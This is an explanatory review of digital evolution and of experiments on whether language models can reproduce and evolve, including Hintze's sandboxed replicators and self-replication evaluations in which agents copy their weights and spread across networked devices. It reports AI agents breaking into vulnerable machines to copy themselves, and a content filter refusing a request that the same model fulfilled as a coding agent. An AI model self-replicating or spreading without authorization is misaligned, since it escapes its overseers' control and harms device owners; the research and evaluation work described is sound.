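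A missing bracket can stop a Python program, and a name has to match exactly wherever it occurs. Machine code has few rules of grammar but is brittle for another reason, which Ray (1995) explains in *The Genetic Language*. An instruction for a real processor typically takes 16 to 32 bits, which allows between tens of thousands and billions of possible patterns, mostly because instructions contain numbers, such as the address to jump to. DNA has only 64 three-letter "words", which stand for 20 amino acids. Ray suspected that a random swap among 64 words is much more likely to produce something meaningful than a random swap among billions, but he had no data on this.

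Large programs withstand some kinds of random change surprisingly well. In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues randomly deleted, copied or swapped pieces of 22 programs totalling over 150,000 lines of code. On average, 36.8% of the changes left a program still passing all its tests, and the figure for the least robust program was 21.2%. Some changes make no difference to the result. For example, a program that sorts the left part of a list and then the right part works just as well if the two steps are swapped. Robustness had little to do with how thoroughly the tests covered the code, so thin testing does not explain much of the result. *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019) also found this robustness in Java programs.

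The two findings are compatible because they involved different kinds of changes. Schulte and colleagues moved whole statements or instructions that were already valid, while the errors in Hintze's replicator changed individual characters. Nearly all of his program was also essential. Whether code is brittle therefore depends on what an error changes and how much of the program is essential.

### Making errors survivable

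Ray designed Tierra's language to be more tolerant of errors. All 32 five-bit patterns are valid instructions, so flipping a bit always produces another valid instruction. The processor skips any instruction that makes no sense in its context. Ray also removed numbers from the instructions, so Tierra's programs find places in memory by matching patterns.

Tierra's programs evolved, but Ray conceded that he had learned nothing about which features of their language mattered, because he had tested only one language. He later compared it with three more and found that programs evolved better in some of the languages than in others, but he still could not explain why.

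Bryson and Ofria (2013), in *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures*, tested the question more systematically by modifying Avida's language in many ways and running 200 populations with each version in each of seven environments. Two modifications clearly helped in most environments. One let programs specify more precisely which stored numbers an instruction should use, and the other split a combined input-and-output instruction into two. Some modifications did harm, and most made no consistent difference. Since every version began from a language that already tolerated errors, the result suggests that a language's finer details matter little once it tolerates errors.

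Another remedy is to give the program parts that can change without consequences. Hintze added 1,027 bytes of comments, which Python ignores. In one offspring, the word "ever" in a comment had changed to "evs.", and all 20 of its own offspring inherited the error. This showed that mutations could be inherited in his system, although this one did not benefit the program.

Neutral changes can help a population evolve by bringing it closer to new abilities. Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2017), in *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism*, studied Avida programs of 100 instructions and grouped them by which of nine logic operations they could perform. Two programs with the same abilities could differ at all 100 positions, yet long chains of single changes that kept those abilities intact often connected them. A population can drift along such a chain without losing abilities,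 and the new abilities it could gain with one more change vary along the chain. Among the 13 sets of abilities whose frequency the researchers could estimate, those that best withstood mutation also gave access to the most new sets.

Fortuna and colleagues attribute much of this robustness to their programs having more instructions than they needed. Schulte and colleagues found a practical use for the same effect. They planted bugs in 11 programs and produced 5,000 neutral variants of each, checking neutrality with tests that did not reveal the bug. For eight of the programs, at least one variant repaired the bug.

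Selection for fast copying can use up this slack. In a follow-up study, LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2015), in *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, examined 75 random replicators whose length was fixed at 15 instructions. Sixty-two of them shared a design that can become very fast. Twelve had a slower design, which runs through its copying loop 14 or 15 times just to reach the right starting position. (One replicator mixed the two.) The researchers evolved all of them under two regimes, one that rewarded only fast copying and one that also rewarded logic operations:

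| | Fast design (62) | Slow design (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying speed after evolution | Includes all the fastest | Includes many of the slowest |
| Evolved a logic operation in all ten populations | 1 | 7 |
| Never evolved a logic operation | 36 | 2 |

The researchers then let each replicator adapt to copy quickly before they rewarded logic operations. The number of fast-design replicators that evolved any operation fell from 26 to 7, while the slow design did about as well as before. Improvements in copying had apparently taken up positions in the genome that the logic operations needed. The slow design evolved fewer such improvements, so more of its genome stayed neutral and free to change. A replicator that readily evolves faster copying can therefore be poor at evolving other functions.

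Modular construction limits the damage from an error because a change to one part leaves the others working. In von Neumann's machine, for example, an error in the description of an optional device did not affect reproduction. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Taylor, 2015) lists five requirements, one of which is that viable individuals must often be a mutation away from other viable individuals. The paper links this requirement to modular and loosely coupled structures.

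Modules can also help programs evolve new abilities. Fortuna and colleagues found that a single mutation is more likely to kill an Avida program with complex abilities than one with simple abilities. But it is also more likely to give the complex program a new ability, even after accounting for abilities being easier to lose than to gain. They think this is because complex programs contain more building blocks that mutations can alter and recombine.

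Programs can also evolve more easily if several small contributions add up to one trait. Hintze's next replicator calculated the settings for training its model from 48 lines of simple arithmetic, which he called genes, instead of having the settings written directly into its code. It skipped any line it could not read. Suppose four lines contribute 6, 5, −4 and 3 to a setting, for a total of 10. An error that ruins the last line lowers the setting to 7, and one that ruins the third raises it to 14. In both cases the slightly altered program still runs, and selection can act on the difference. Hintze also interleaved the lines for different settings so that a burst of errors would rarely destroy several lines for the same setting.

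Finally, a program can confine most mutations to a region where they are likely to be useful. Another of Hintze's replicators carried a table of 64 letters that controlled a simulated agent. The program trained its model to vary each of these letters about one time in sixteen and to copy everything else faithfully. Offspring typically differed from their parent in about four letters of the table, and 16 of 20 were identical to it everywhere else.

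This method has two weaknesses. The code that directs the mutations can itself mutate, and in one lineage an error left the replicator unable to write three of the table's twelve possible letters. The method also requires someone to know beforehand where useful variation is likely, as Hintze did because he had chosen the task.

### The error threshold

Even when a program can survive a single copying error, too many errors destroy what selection has built up. The chemist Manfred Eigen showed in 1971 that the accuracy of copying limits the length of the genome that selection can maintain.

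Let *q* be the probability of copying one symbol correctly and *L* the number of symbols in the genome. If errors are independent, a whole copy is exact with probability *q<sup>L</sup>*. Suppose the best type makes *s* copies for every copy that any other type makes, and ignore the rare mutations that turn another type back into the best one. If a population has *n* individuals of the best type and *m* others, then one round later it has:

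- *s q<sup>L</sup> n* of the best type;
- *m* + *s*(1 − *q<sup>L</sup>*)*n* others, where the second term counts the faulty copies of the best type.

While the best type is rare, the faulty copies hardly add to the others. The ratio of the best type to the rest is then multiplied by *s q<sup>L</sup>* in each round, so the best type can persist only if

*s q<sup>L</sup>* > 1

Taking logarithms gives the greatest length that selection can maintain:

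*L* < ln *s* / (−ln *q*) ≈ ln *s* / (1 − *q*)

With 99.9% accuracy per symbol (*q* = 0.999) and a tenfold copying advantage (*s* = 10), the limit is 2.3026 / 0.0010005, or about 2,300 symbols. Below the limit, the best type's share of the population settles at (*s q<sup>L</sup>* − 1)/(*s* − 1):

| Genome length | Exact copies | *s q<sup>L</sup>* | Final share of the best type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61% | 6.06 | 56% |
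| 1,000 | 37% | 3.68 | 30% |
| 2,000 | 14% | 1.35 | 4% |
| 2,300 | 10% | 1.001 | 0.02% |
| 2,500 | 8% | 0.82 | 0 |

At a length of 2,500 symbols, the best type still copies itself ten times as fast as its rivals, but copying errors destroy it faster than it can replace itself.

Accuracy affects the limit far more than the copying advantage does. Doubling the advantage to 20 raises the limit only to about 3,000 symbols, while dividing the error rate by ten raises it to about 23,000. With a more ordinary advantage of 10% (*s* = 1.1), selection could maintain only 95 symbols at the original accuracy.

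The formula assumes that every error is harmful. If a third of errors are harmless, the limit rises by half, to about 3,450 symbols, so neutral stretches help here too. The formula also assumes that faulty copies survive to compete. In Hintze's first replicator, all faulty copies died, and the lineage could continue as long as each individual left enough exact copies, which it easily did.

The well-known digital worlds stay far from the threshold. Tierra's ancestor had only 80 instructions, so even with an error in every 1,000 instructions copied, 92% of its copies would be exact. The threshold constrains ordinary software even less, because computers copy files of any practical size with almost no errors. Software that multiplies by plain file copying has the opposite problem of hardly varying at all.

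### Why selection lowers mutation rates

In *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008) used Avida programs with genomes of 100 instructions to test whether selection favours mutation rates that help populations adapt. They first ran populations at 15 fixed mutation rates, each for about 15,000 generations. Populations adapted best at roughly 4.6 mutations per offspring.

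The researchers then made the mutation rate itself heritable and let it evolve. It ended up far below the best rate, 4.6, whether it started at 10 or at 0.001. In populations that started at 10, it fell to 4.6 and kept falling. Fitness rose far less as a result. A typical population held at 4.6 ended more than 10<sup>14</sup> times as fit as its ancestor. When the rate could evolve, a typical population ended about 40,000 times as fit if the rate started high and 17 times as fit if it started low.

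The reason is that the harm from mutation usually comes sooner than the benefit. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* reports that, typically, some mutations in Avida are neutral, most of the others are harmful or lethal, and a few are beneficial. A lineage with a high mutation rate therefore loses offspring in every generation, while improvements that would make up for the loss are rare and come later. Clune and colleagues demonstrated this by having programs that mutated at the best long-term rate compete against identical programs that did not mutate. The programs without mutation drove their rivals extinct within 40 generations in all 50 trials, although they could not improve afterwards.

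How far the mutation rate falls depends on the fitness landscape. Clune and colleagues built a simple landscape where they could put a "valley" of low fitness between a good genome and a better one. Mutation rates evolved close to the best value when the valley was absent or narrow, but fell orders of magnitude below it when the valley was wide, even though crossing a wide valley requires more mutation. Crossing takes so long that low-mutation lineages can take over first, and their spread makes a crossing even less likely.

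To test whether the wait was responsible, the researchers ran 250 contests between the best mutation rate and one a quarter as high, and the lower rate took over in 24. When they started a single high-rate individual on the far side of the valley, so its lineage did not have to wait to cross, the lower rate never took over.

A changing environment can favour more variation, but it does not reliably solve the problem of low mutation rates. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* describes Earl and Deem's simulation of protein evolution, in which faster or larger environmental shifts selected for larger mutational steps. But when Clune and colleagues tried changing environments in Avida, mutation rates still evolved to be too low.

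The mutation rate of living things cannot fall to zero, partly because more accurate copying requires more resources. Software has no such limit, and Hintze points out that a language-model replicator could switch off its mutation. A self-copying program that spreads without supervision might therefore become more uniform, unless new variation comes from something other than copying errors.

### Sources of variation that most organisms lack

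One such source is learning. Most organisms do not genetically pass on what they learn during their lives, but AI models can easily inherit what earlier models learned, a process called Lamarckian inheritance. Training changes a model's weights, and any copy of the trained weights includes those changes. People already routinely train existing models further and share the results.

It differs from the Baldwin effect, which *Instrumental succession* (2026) also describes. In the Baldwin effect, individuals do not inherit what their parents learned. Learning a useful behaviour raises fitness, and selection then favours genes that make the behaviour easier to learn. Eventually the behaviour may become partly innate.

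Lamarckian inheritance also passes on harmful changes. Von Neumann's machine did not pass on damage to its body, but a model's weights serve as both tape and body, so a copy inherits any bad behavior the original learned in training.

The idea that a lineage of self-copying models could build up adaptations in this way is still conjecture. Hintze suggests that a model might copy its weights and train the copy on a collection of text that it also inherits and varies, but he did not test this.

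Software can also take working parts from unrelated lineages. Bacteria do this when they acquire genes for antibiotic resistance from other species, a process called horizontal gene transfer, but most animals rarely do. Taylor noted in 2015 that artificial-life researchers had explored this process much less than its importance in biology warrants. On a small scale, pieces of code have moved between programs in Tierra and in the soup of Cicala and colleagues.

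In current AI, it is people who exchange parts between models, by merging the models' weights or attaching adapters (small sets of extra weights). But a part has to fit the system that receives it. An adapter made for one model will generally not work in another with a different structure, whereas ordinary code with a clear interface can work in many programs.

The third source of variation is a language model that proposes changes. Unlike random errors, these changes can take into account what the code is for, so they have a fair chance of working. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2026) presents ERA, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites scientific programs while a search procedure keeps track of the versions that score well. ERA reached expert level in fields as different as forecasting neural activity and numerical analysis. Brittleness matters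 much less here because the language model can change many lines at once and keep them consistent. It can therefore cross a fitness valley in one step, where random mutation would need several harmful ones.

According to Open Forum, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry go further, arguing that a large language model could combine these abilities. It could predict what it needs to replicate and survive, then find suitable code and build it into itself. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports that they compare this to cancer, which co-opts developmental programs already in the body's genome. It also reports that they acknowledged open-ended self-improvement was still confined to sandboxes (isolated test environments).

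Each step of this scenario is plausible for a capable model, but the scenario as a whole remains conjecture. ERA's success does not settle the question, because ERA receives a score for every program it tries, which quickly shows whether a change helped. For a program spreading by itself, the evidence would be how many of its copies survived, which would take longer to gather and depend partly on luck.

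## Whether language models can reproduce and evolve

A language model could leave offspring in several ways, and what the offspring inherit differs from one to the next. Hintze distinguishes five:

| Way of reproducing | What the offspring inherits | Source of variation | Cost of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | The weights, exactly | None | Copying a file |
| Training from a genome | A string of text | Errors in writing out the text | Training a small model |
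| Copying and mutating the weights | The altered weights | Random changes to the weights | Copying a file |
| Teaching | A genome and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing out the genome | Days of computing |
| Copying and fine-tuning | The weights and a collection of text | Changes to the collection | A short period of further training |

Other researchers have shown that capable models can do the first. Hintze tested the next three, mostly on very small models, and he knows of nobody who has tried the last.

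### Exact copies of the weights

A language model ordinarily has no access to its own weights, but an agent that can use the file system where they are stored can copy them and start a second instance. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China tested this with two openly available models, both weaker than the best models of the time. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* reports that Llama 3.1 70B made a running copy of itself on a separate file system in 50% of trials, and Qwen2.5 72B did so in 90%. It also identifies gaps in the study's statistics.

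In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues split self-replication into parts and tested them with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks. The tasks cover obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, setting up copies on other computers and keeping them running for long periods. The five leading models they tested succeeded at many of the parts and were improving rapidly, but did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. Those models are now well over a year old. In 2026, Palisade Research reported that AI agents could break into vulnerable machines on a network and copy themselves there, and that the copies could repeat the process.

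More recently, Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, reported experiments at the AI company Anthropic on whether small models could spread across household devices. The experiments tested each necessary ability separately. A model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The researchers also ran a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 cheap Android TV boxes. It produced 0.39 tokens, or word fragments, per second, so 100 words would take five or six minutes.

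Zhou and Freeman tested copying on a closed network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, an openly available model, reached all eight in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. Zhou and Freeman's rough estimate is that a small model will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate. They expect such a replicator to spread slowly, taking days to double in number.

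The network was much easier to spread through than a real one. KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*, a Reuters report, notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports the researchers' disclosure that the imitation devices accepted connections without a login, so the success rate is an upper limit on what would happen outside the laboratory. The researchers also disclosed that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout because the devices were too small for it.

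Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that no model had replicated itself, hacked anything or acted on its own initiative, and that Anthropic had set up the tests to succeed. He has a point about self-replication, because a replicator's copies must be able to make copies in turn, and no device in the network ended up running the model that had directed the copying. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes Zhou and Freeman themselves as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". But the experiments do show that an openly available model can carry out the whole sequence when nothing resists it.

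Even fully successful self-replication would not be evolution, because copies of a model's weights would still be identical after a thousand generations. Some copies will leave more offspring than others because they run on faster machines, but their offspring will not inherit that advantage. If two different models were spreading, the one that copied itself faster could displace the other, but the population would then stop changing.

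Besides its weights, however, an agent can copy its prompt, its notes and the software that connects it to its tools. These are easy to edit, so a population of agents with identical weights could still contain heritable variation. The copying tests measured whether copies succeeded, so they don't show whether such differences would build up.

### A genome that trains the next model

Hintze's models rebuild their offspring from scratch, so every generation has a chance to differ from the last. Each organism consists of a genome, which is a string of text, and a small language model trained on it. They reproduce in a sandboxed environment that he calls the box:

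1. The box runs the genome as a program, which writes and starts a second program, the trainer.
2. The trainer builds a new language model and trains it to continue the phrase "Let there be life!" with the text of the genome.
3. The box gives the trained model that phrase, and the model writes out a genome, one byte at a time.
4. The box runs the new genome in the same way, and the cycle repeats.

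The genome is thus used in two ways, like von Neumann's tape. The box executes it, and the model memorizes it. The box applies the same rules to every organism and never inspects a genome. It also blocks network access and keeps organisms out of one another's folders, so an offspring cannot take a shortcut by copying its parent's weights.

Mutations arise in the third step. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next byte, and the box draws one at random according to those probabilities. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of the correct byte at position *i* when everything before it is correct, then a genome of *L* bytes comes out exact with probability

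*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p<sub>L</sub>*

A model that has memorized its genome well gives each correct byte a probability close to 1. The box fixes the method for sampling bytes from these probabilities, so an organism can make errors rarer only by changing the probabilities its model produces.

Hintze's first replicator, the 1,791-byte program that left 43 exact copies among 60 offspring, trained a model with about 1.2 million parameters. If every byte had the same chance of error, *e*, then

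(1 − *e*)<sup>1791</sup> = 43/60, so *e* ≈ 0.333 / 1791 ≈ 0.00019

That is about 1.9 errors in every 10,000 bytes. The estimate is rough because it comes from only sixty offspring, and the rate could be between about one and three in 10,000. It counts each error once, even if the error changes several bytes. The fatal error in the name of the saved model, for instance, changed four bytes in a row.

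Claude Opus 5.5, a large model from Anthropic, wrote this genome and Hintze's later ones while working as his coding agent. Hintze also gave other models a description of the box and asked each to write a genome. Each model had up to five attempts and received an error report after each failure. To succeed, a genome had to produce a grandchild that could itself reproduce. Five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two of seven openly available models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. None of the 18 smaller or compressed models that Hintze ran on his own computers succeeded. He tested most models in only one conversation, so a failure is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

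The only refusal came from Opus 5.5, where the provider's content filter blocked Hintze's direct request. Yet the same model had written the other genomes while working as his assistant. Two of the successful genomes amplify the network's outputs before the box draws from them, which makes copying errors rarer.

### Selection for better copying

The first replicator copied itself too accurately to leave much room for selection, so Hintze built a less accurate one. He gave it a very low learning rate, so training adjusted its weights in tiny steps and its model memorized the genome poorly. Only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Its settings were calculated by 48 lines of arithmetic that an error could alter without stopping the program.

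A population of 100 such organisms then competed for computing power. In every generation, each organism received a budget *B* of 40 trillion arithmetic operations. Training its own model used up *C* of these, and each offspring cost a further *R*, or one trillion. The number of offspring was therefore

*k* = (*B* − *C*)/*R*, rounded down, or zero if training used the whole budget

The ancestor needed 15.6 trillion operations for training and so left 24 offspring. The box pooled all the offspring, working or not, and drew 100 at random for the next generation. An organism could leave more offspring by training with fewer operations, or more working offspring by memorizing its genome better.

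The population nearly failed at the start. Since so few offspring were exact copies, only 7 to 12 of the 100 organisms in generations one to three could reproduce. But after 16 generations, the average share of exact copies had risen from 5.5% to 92%. Two mutations account for the rise, and all 88 working organisms in the last generation had inherited both:

| | Training cost (trillion operations) | Offspring | Exact copies among them |
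|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 15.6 | 24 | 2 |
| Carrier of the first mutation | 18.5 | 21 | 12 |
| Carrier of both | 14.5 | 25 | 21 |

Each mutation deleted a line break, joining two lines of arithmetic into one that the program could not read and therefore skipped. The first removed a line that made the model narrower. This made training take more computation, so the mutant left fewer offspring than its ancestor, but six times as many of them were exact copies. The second removed a line that lowered the learning rate, so the rate rose by a factor of two and a half.

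In this experiment, selection mostly undid a handicap that Hintze had built in and added no new mechanisms, and he reports only one population. Still, organisms with different inherited settings left different numbers of working offspring, which is the one condition for evolution that the earlier replicators had not shown.

In an earlier version of the experiment, the box chose parents by speed alone, in proportion to 1/*C*, without checking whether their offspring worked. One mutant's settings were so badly damaged that it barely trained its model, which made it extremely fast. In generation 17 it received 99 of the 100 parent slots, but its offspring could not reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18. The mutant could never have spread if the box had counted working offspring instead of measuring only speed, which is one component of fitness.

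Hintze ran these tests to find out whether language models could count as alive under a definition common in biology, which requires a self-sustaining system capable of Darwinian evolution. He concludes that his replicators qualify in the way viruses do. One could object that they are not self-sustaining, because the box runs the programs, does the training and draws the bytes. He replies that no organism builds itself unaided, and that even humans need a mate and amino acids they cannot make. But his replicators depend on their surroundings for nearly everything except information.

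### What adapts and what drifts

In the population, selection could improve only copying. To test whether a replicator could also adapt to a task, Hintze gave three replicators extra content and followed each as a single line of descent, because following whole populations for hundreds of generations would have been too expensive. At every step, the fittest child tested replaced its parent, even if it was less fit than the parent.

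In the first two lineages, fitness was

*F* = *A*²/*C*

where *A* is the share of an organism's offspring that work and *C* is the average training cost. Squaring *A* makes the measure proportional to the number of working grandchildren for a given amount of computing. If half the children work and half of theirs do, a quarter of the possible grandchildren exist.

The genome of the first lineage included an abridged short story, *Moxon's Master* by Ambrose Bierce, as comments that had no effect on the program. The number of operations this lineage needed to make a copy fell from 60 trillion to 2.6 billion, a reduction of more than 20,000-fold. The lineage also lost its attention layer, the part of a language model that relates each piece of text to what came before. A model that only outputs one fixed string does not need attention, because it can store which byte belongs at which position.

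Meanwhile the story lost its title, words such as "answer" became "answe", and the text shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes. Hintze counts all these changes as drift, but the shortening also meant that later copies took fewer resources to make, so selection may have contributed to it.

The second lineage carried 100 facts as questions and answers. A model trained only to recite its genome could copy every fact but could not answer any of the questions, so Hintze added training on each fact separately. The ancestor then answered all 100. Nothing rewarded this knowledge. After 300 steps, 26 of the fact lines had mutated, mostly in the question, and the model answered 84 correctly. This lineage produced no beneficial mutations.

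The third lineage had the task of controlling an agent six cells wide, which moves left or right while a block falls towards it. The agent has to catch narrow blocks and avoid wide ones. Its four sensors surround a blind spot, so it cannot tell the two sizes apart from a single reading and has to remember what it sensed a moment earlier. A table of 64 letters in the genome controls the agent. Each letter sets the next move and what to remember for one combination of sensor readings and memory.

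This was the replicator that trained its model to vary the table while copying everything else faithfully. In each step, the box scored the tables of 20 offspring on 80 trials and continued with the best one that could reproduce. The share of trials handled correctly rose as follows:

| Step | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47.5% |
| 8 | 80% |
| 41 | 90% |
| 72 | 96% |
| 107 | 100% |

A controller without memory can reach at most 77.5%, so the lineage was using memory by the eighth step. The whole run took an hour and a quarter on one GPU.

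The language model copied and varied the table but brought no insight into the task. It never played the game, because the box read the table directly from the genome, and the search improved about as fast when a simple program altered the table instead. The result still shows that a language model's sampling errors can supply the variation for cumulative adaptation if they fall in the right place.

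Selection in this lineage did not depend on how much computation copying required, and the replicator deteriorated. In the second step, a mutation damaged the rule for when to stop training. This doubled the computation needed to make a copy, but the mutation stayed in the lineage. The error that left the replicator unable to write three of the table's letters came at step 97, ten steps before the controller was perfect.

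### Weights as the genome

Training a new model in every generation takes a lot of computation, so Hintze also tried passing on the weights with small random changes. This reverses the roles of text and weights, making the weights the genome and the text part of the phenotype. The text, which the model writes, is a program that loads the parent's weights, alters a few of them and saves the result as the offspring. An error in writing the text can damage one organism and its child, but only changes to the weights are inherited.

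Each model had 10,761 weights. Its text also contained a controller for the falling-block task, with every entry written eight times and read by majority vote to protect it from errors. Each additional trial the controller handled correctly raised an organism's expected number of offspring by 20%, if its program worked. Hintze started 100 populations of 100 organisms at each of four mutation rates and followed them for up to 5,000 generations. At the highest rate, about one weight changed per offspring, while at the lowest only about one offspring in thirty had any change.

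The controllers' average score rose from 50% to between 57 and 60% at best, then stalled. No population came near the perfect score that the text-based lineage had reached in 107 steps.

The populations also lost the ability to reproduce, and lost it faster at higher mutation rates. At the highest rate, most died out. Biologists call this mutational meltdown, in which harmful mutations accumulate in a small population faster than selection can remove them. The program made up about 70% of the text and the controller 30% or less, so most mutations with a visible effect damaged the program.

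Twelve populations at the highest mutation rate escaped in another way. Their models began to write two stray characters in the line that mutates the weights, which turned the rest of that line into a comment. The program still contained the mutation rate setting but no longer used it, so from then on every child had exactly the same weights as its parent. The same two characters appeared independently in all twelve populations. Such a variant takes over because none of its children carries a lethal mutation. This is an extreme case of selection lowering mutation rates.

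Hintze then tried to prevent freezing by giving a fitness of zero to any child identical to its parent. All 80 populations he ran under this rule died out. Some melted down, and in others too few children differed from their parents to keep the population going.

These populations needed mutation to improve the controller, but the damage it did to the copying program outweighed the gains. The lineage that solved the task had avoided this problem by confining most variation to the table. This is much harder in a neural network, because no particular set of weights corresponds neatly to the controller. Hintze tested only a narrow range of designs and leaves open whether a better one could resolve the conflict. His results are stronger evidence against blind mutation of weights than against inheriting weights.

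### Teaching a child

All these models knew little beyond their own genomes. A useful language model knows far more than it could write into one. Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest models of the Qwen family from the Chinese company Alibaba, learned from about 36 trillion tokens of text, which it neither stores word for word nor can hand on. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training it took about

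6 × (0.6 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (36 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup>

operations. That is about two billion times as much as one copy of the most expensive small replicator.

Hintze tested whether such a model could teach a child instead. He first trained Qwen3-0.6B to write out a genome on request, because it was too weak to compose one. When run, the genome collects text that the parent writes without any prompt. It then builds a model of the same design with random weights and trains it to match the parent's predictions. The child learns how probable the parent considers every possible next token, which is much more informative than the finished text alone. If the parent gives token *v* the probability *p*(*v*) and the child gives it *c*(*v*), the training tries to reduce the difference

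Σ *p*(*v*) ln(*p*(*v*)/*c*(*v*))

which is zero only when the two agree completely. At regular intervals the child also practises the genome itself.

The child model learned to write out the genome long before it learned most of its parent's knowledge. After it had trained on about a billion tokens, most of the genomes it wrote worked, and many were exact copies. A genome from a child trained on 800 million tokens was successfully used to train a grandchild, although Hintze measured abilities only in the first generation.

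He expressed what the child retained as a share of the parent's margin over guessing:

recovery = (child's score − chance) / (parent's score − chance)

On a test with four possible answers, for example, chance is 25%. If the parent scored 61% and the child 37%, they would be 36 and 12 points above chance, so the recovery would be 12/36, or one third. The child achieved about that across seven standard tests after two billion tokens. The curve that best fits the results levels off at a recovery of 0.41, but a straight line fits about as well, so it is unclear from these results whether more training would eventually close the gap. The measured difference between the two models' predictions, however, was clearly approaching a value above zero.

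The child agreed with its parent most on text similar to what the parent wrote without a prompt, and less on less similar text. It also kept more of the facts its parent was most confident about. This fits earlier findings that models trained on other models' output lose whatever is rare in it. Hintze expects each further generation to lose more. If every child kept a third of its parent's margin, a grandchild would have a ninth of the original margin, though nobody has measured this.

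Training a child on two billion tokens took about three days on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, or two days on a rented data-centre processor for $100 to $200. Training a child on ten billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days, and training a population of 100 such children would take about four and a half years on one consumer card. Hintze estimates that a child trained on ten billion tokens would know about two thirds of what its parent knows. This seems inconsistent with a recovery that levels off at 0.41, unless the estimate refers to a different measure of knowledge.

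He also notes that the smallest model able to write a working genome has 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as the model he had the resources to teach. This limits a lineage whose first model must write its own genome, but it matters less if a person or a larger model supplies one, because a small model then only has to pass it on. The more serious obstacle is that the instructions for reproducing survive almost perfectly while the abilities that made the parent useful do not.

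### Copying and fine-tuning

The remaining possibility would combine file copying with learning. A model would copy its weights and also pass on a corpus of training text. The copy would edit the corpus, perhaps adding records of tasks it had completed and removing passages that had not helped. It would then fine-tune itself on the edited corpus, training its existing weights a little further, and pass the new weights and corpus to its own offspring.

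In theory, this method avoids the main failures of the others. The child would inherit knowledge through the copied weights instead of relearning it from samples, and each generation would need one fine-tuning run instead of training from scratch. The variation would be in the text, where a change should usually alter a model's behaviour slightly without affecting the program that copies it, whereas random changes to weights often broke that program.

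Researchers have built several of the parts. Some language models write their own fine-tuning data and update their weights on it. Other experiments merge and mutate populations of models, or evolve sets of additional weights on top of a fixed model. As far as Hintze knows, none of these systems inherits, varies and selects a corpus, and he did not build one that does.

He would call such a lineage "Lamarckian self-modification" and would not count it as alive under the Darwinian definition, because its members pass on what they have learned. But Lewontin's conditions allow acquired traits, so a population of such models could still evolve by natural selection, with learning supplying much of the variation.

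It is less clear that the variation would last. Fine-tuning takes time and can make a model worse, while copying the weights is quick and keeps everything that already works. A copy that skipped the fine-tuning would have the same immediate advantage as the twelve populations that stopped mutating. Models that fine-tune would have to gain enough from each round of training to outpace such copies, which is more likely where conditions change so quickly that a month-old model no longer works well.

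## Open-ended evolution and why digital evolution tends to stall

A lineage that keeps inheriting useful changes can still run out of new ones. Hintze's falling-block controller had nothing left to improve once it scored 100%, and in most artificial-life worlds the interesting changes come early. Taylor informally describes open-ended evolution as evolution in which "new, surprising, and sometimes more complex organisms continue to appear". In 2015 he knew of no artificial system so interesting that its researcher did not want to switch it off. Most such systems still plateau in complexity, according to *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025).

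Researchers have not agreed on an exact definition of open-ended evolution, as *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) notes, but some processes clearly don't qualify. Random drift can alter genomes forever without producing anything that works in a new way. Evolution can also keep replacing one type with another without adding to the variety. Maley, in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, thinks this happened in Tierra, where most innovations after the first parasites drove earlier types extinct and opened up no unused resources. Steady improvement on one task, such as optimizing a bus timetable, doesn't qualify either, because it ends when the timetable can't get any better.

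Growing complexity is a separate matter. Much of life is still single-celled, and Maley notes that its complexity has probably changed little in the last few billion years. A longer genome is also not necessarily more complex. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish measured the complexity of Tierra's programs by estimating how many different genomes would behave identically. The more equivalents a program has, the less information it contains. For example, an 80-instruction program with 32<sup>20</sup> equivalents has a complexity of 60 instructions, because 20 instructions' worth of its code does not affect its behaviour. In a run of six billion executed instructions, programs grew from 80 instructions to as many as 526. But none of the 26 types Standish analysed exceeded the ancestor's complexity of about 70, and one 397 instructions long scored only 34.

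### Counting what persists

Bedau and Packard (1992), in *Measurement of Evolutionary Activity, Teleology, and Life*, proposed a way to measure evolution's output based on the idea that useful innovations last. *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (Bedau, Snyder and Packard, 1998) presents the version that became standard. The researcher chooses a type of component to count, such as genotypes or families of fossil species. Each component has a counter that rises by one for every time step in which the component exists and drops to zero if it dies out. If three genotypes have existed for 100, 40 and 10 steps, the diversity is 3, the total activity is 150 and the mean activity is 50.

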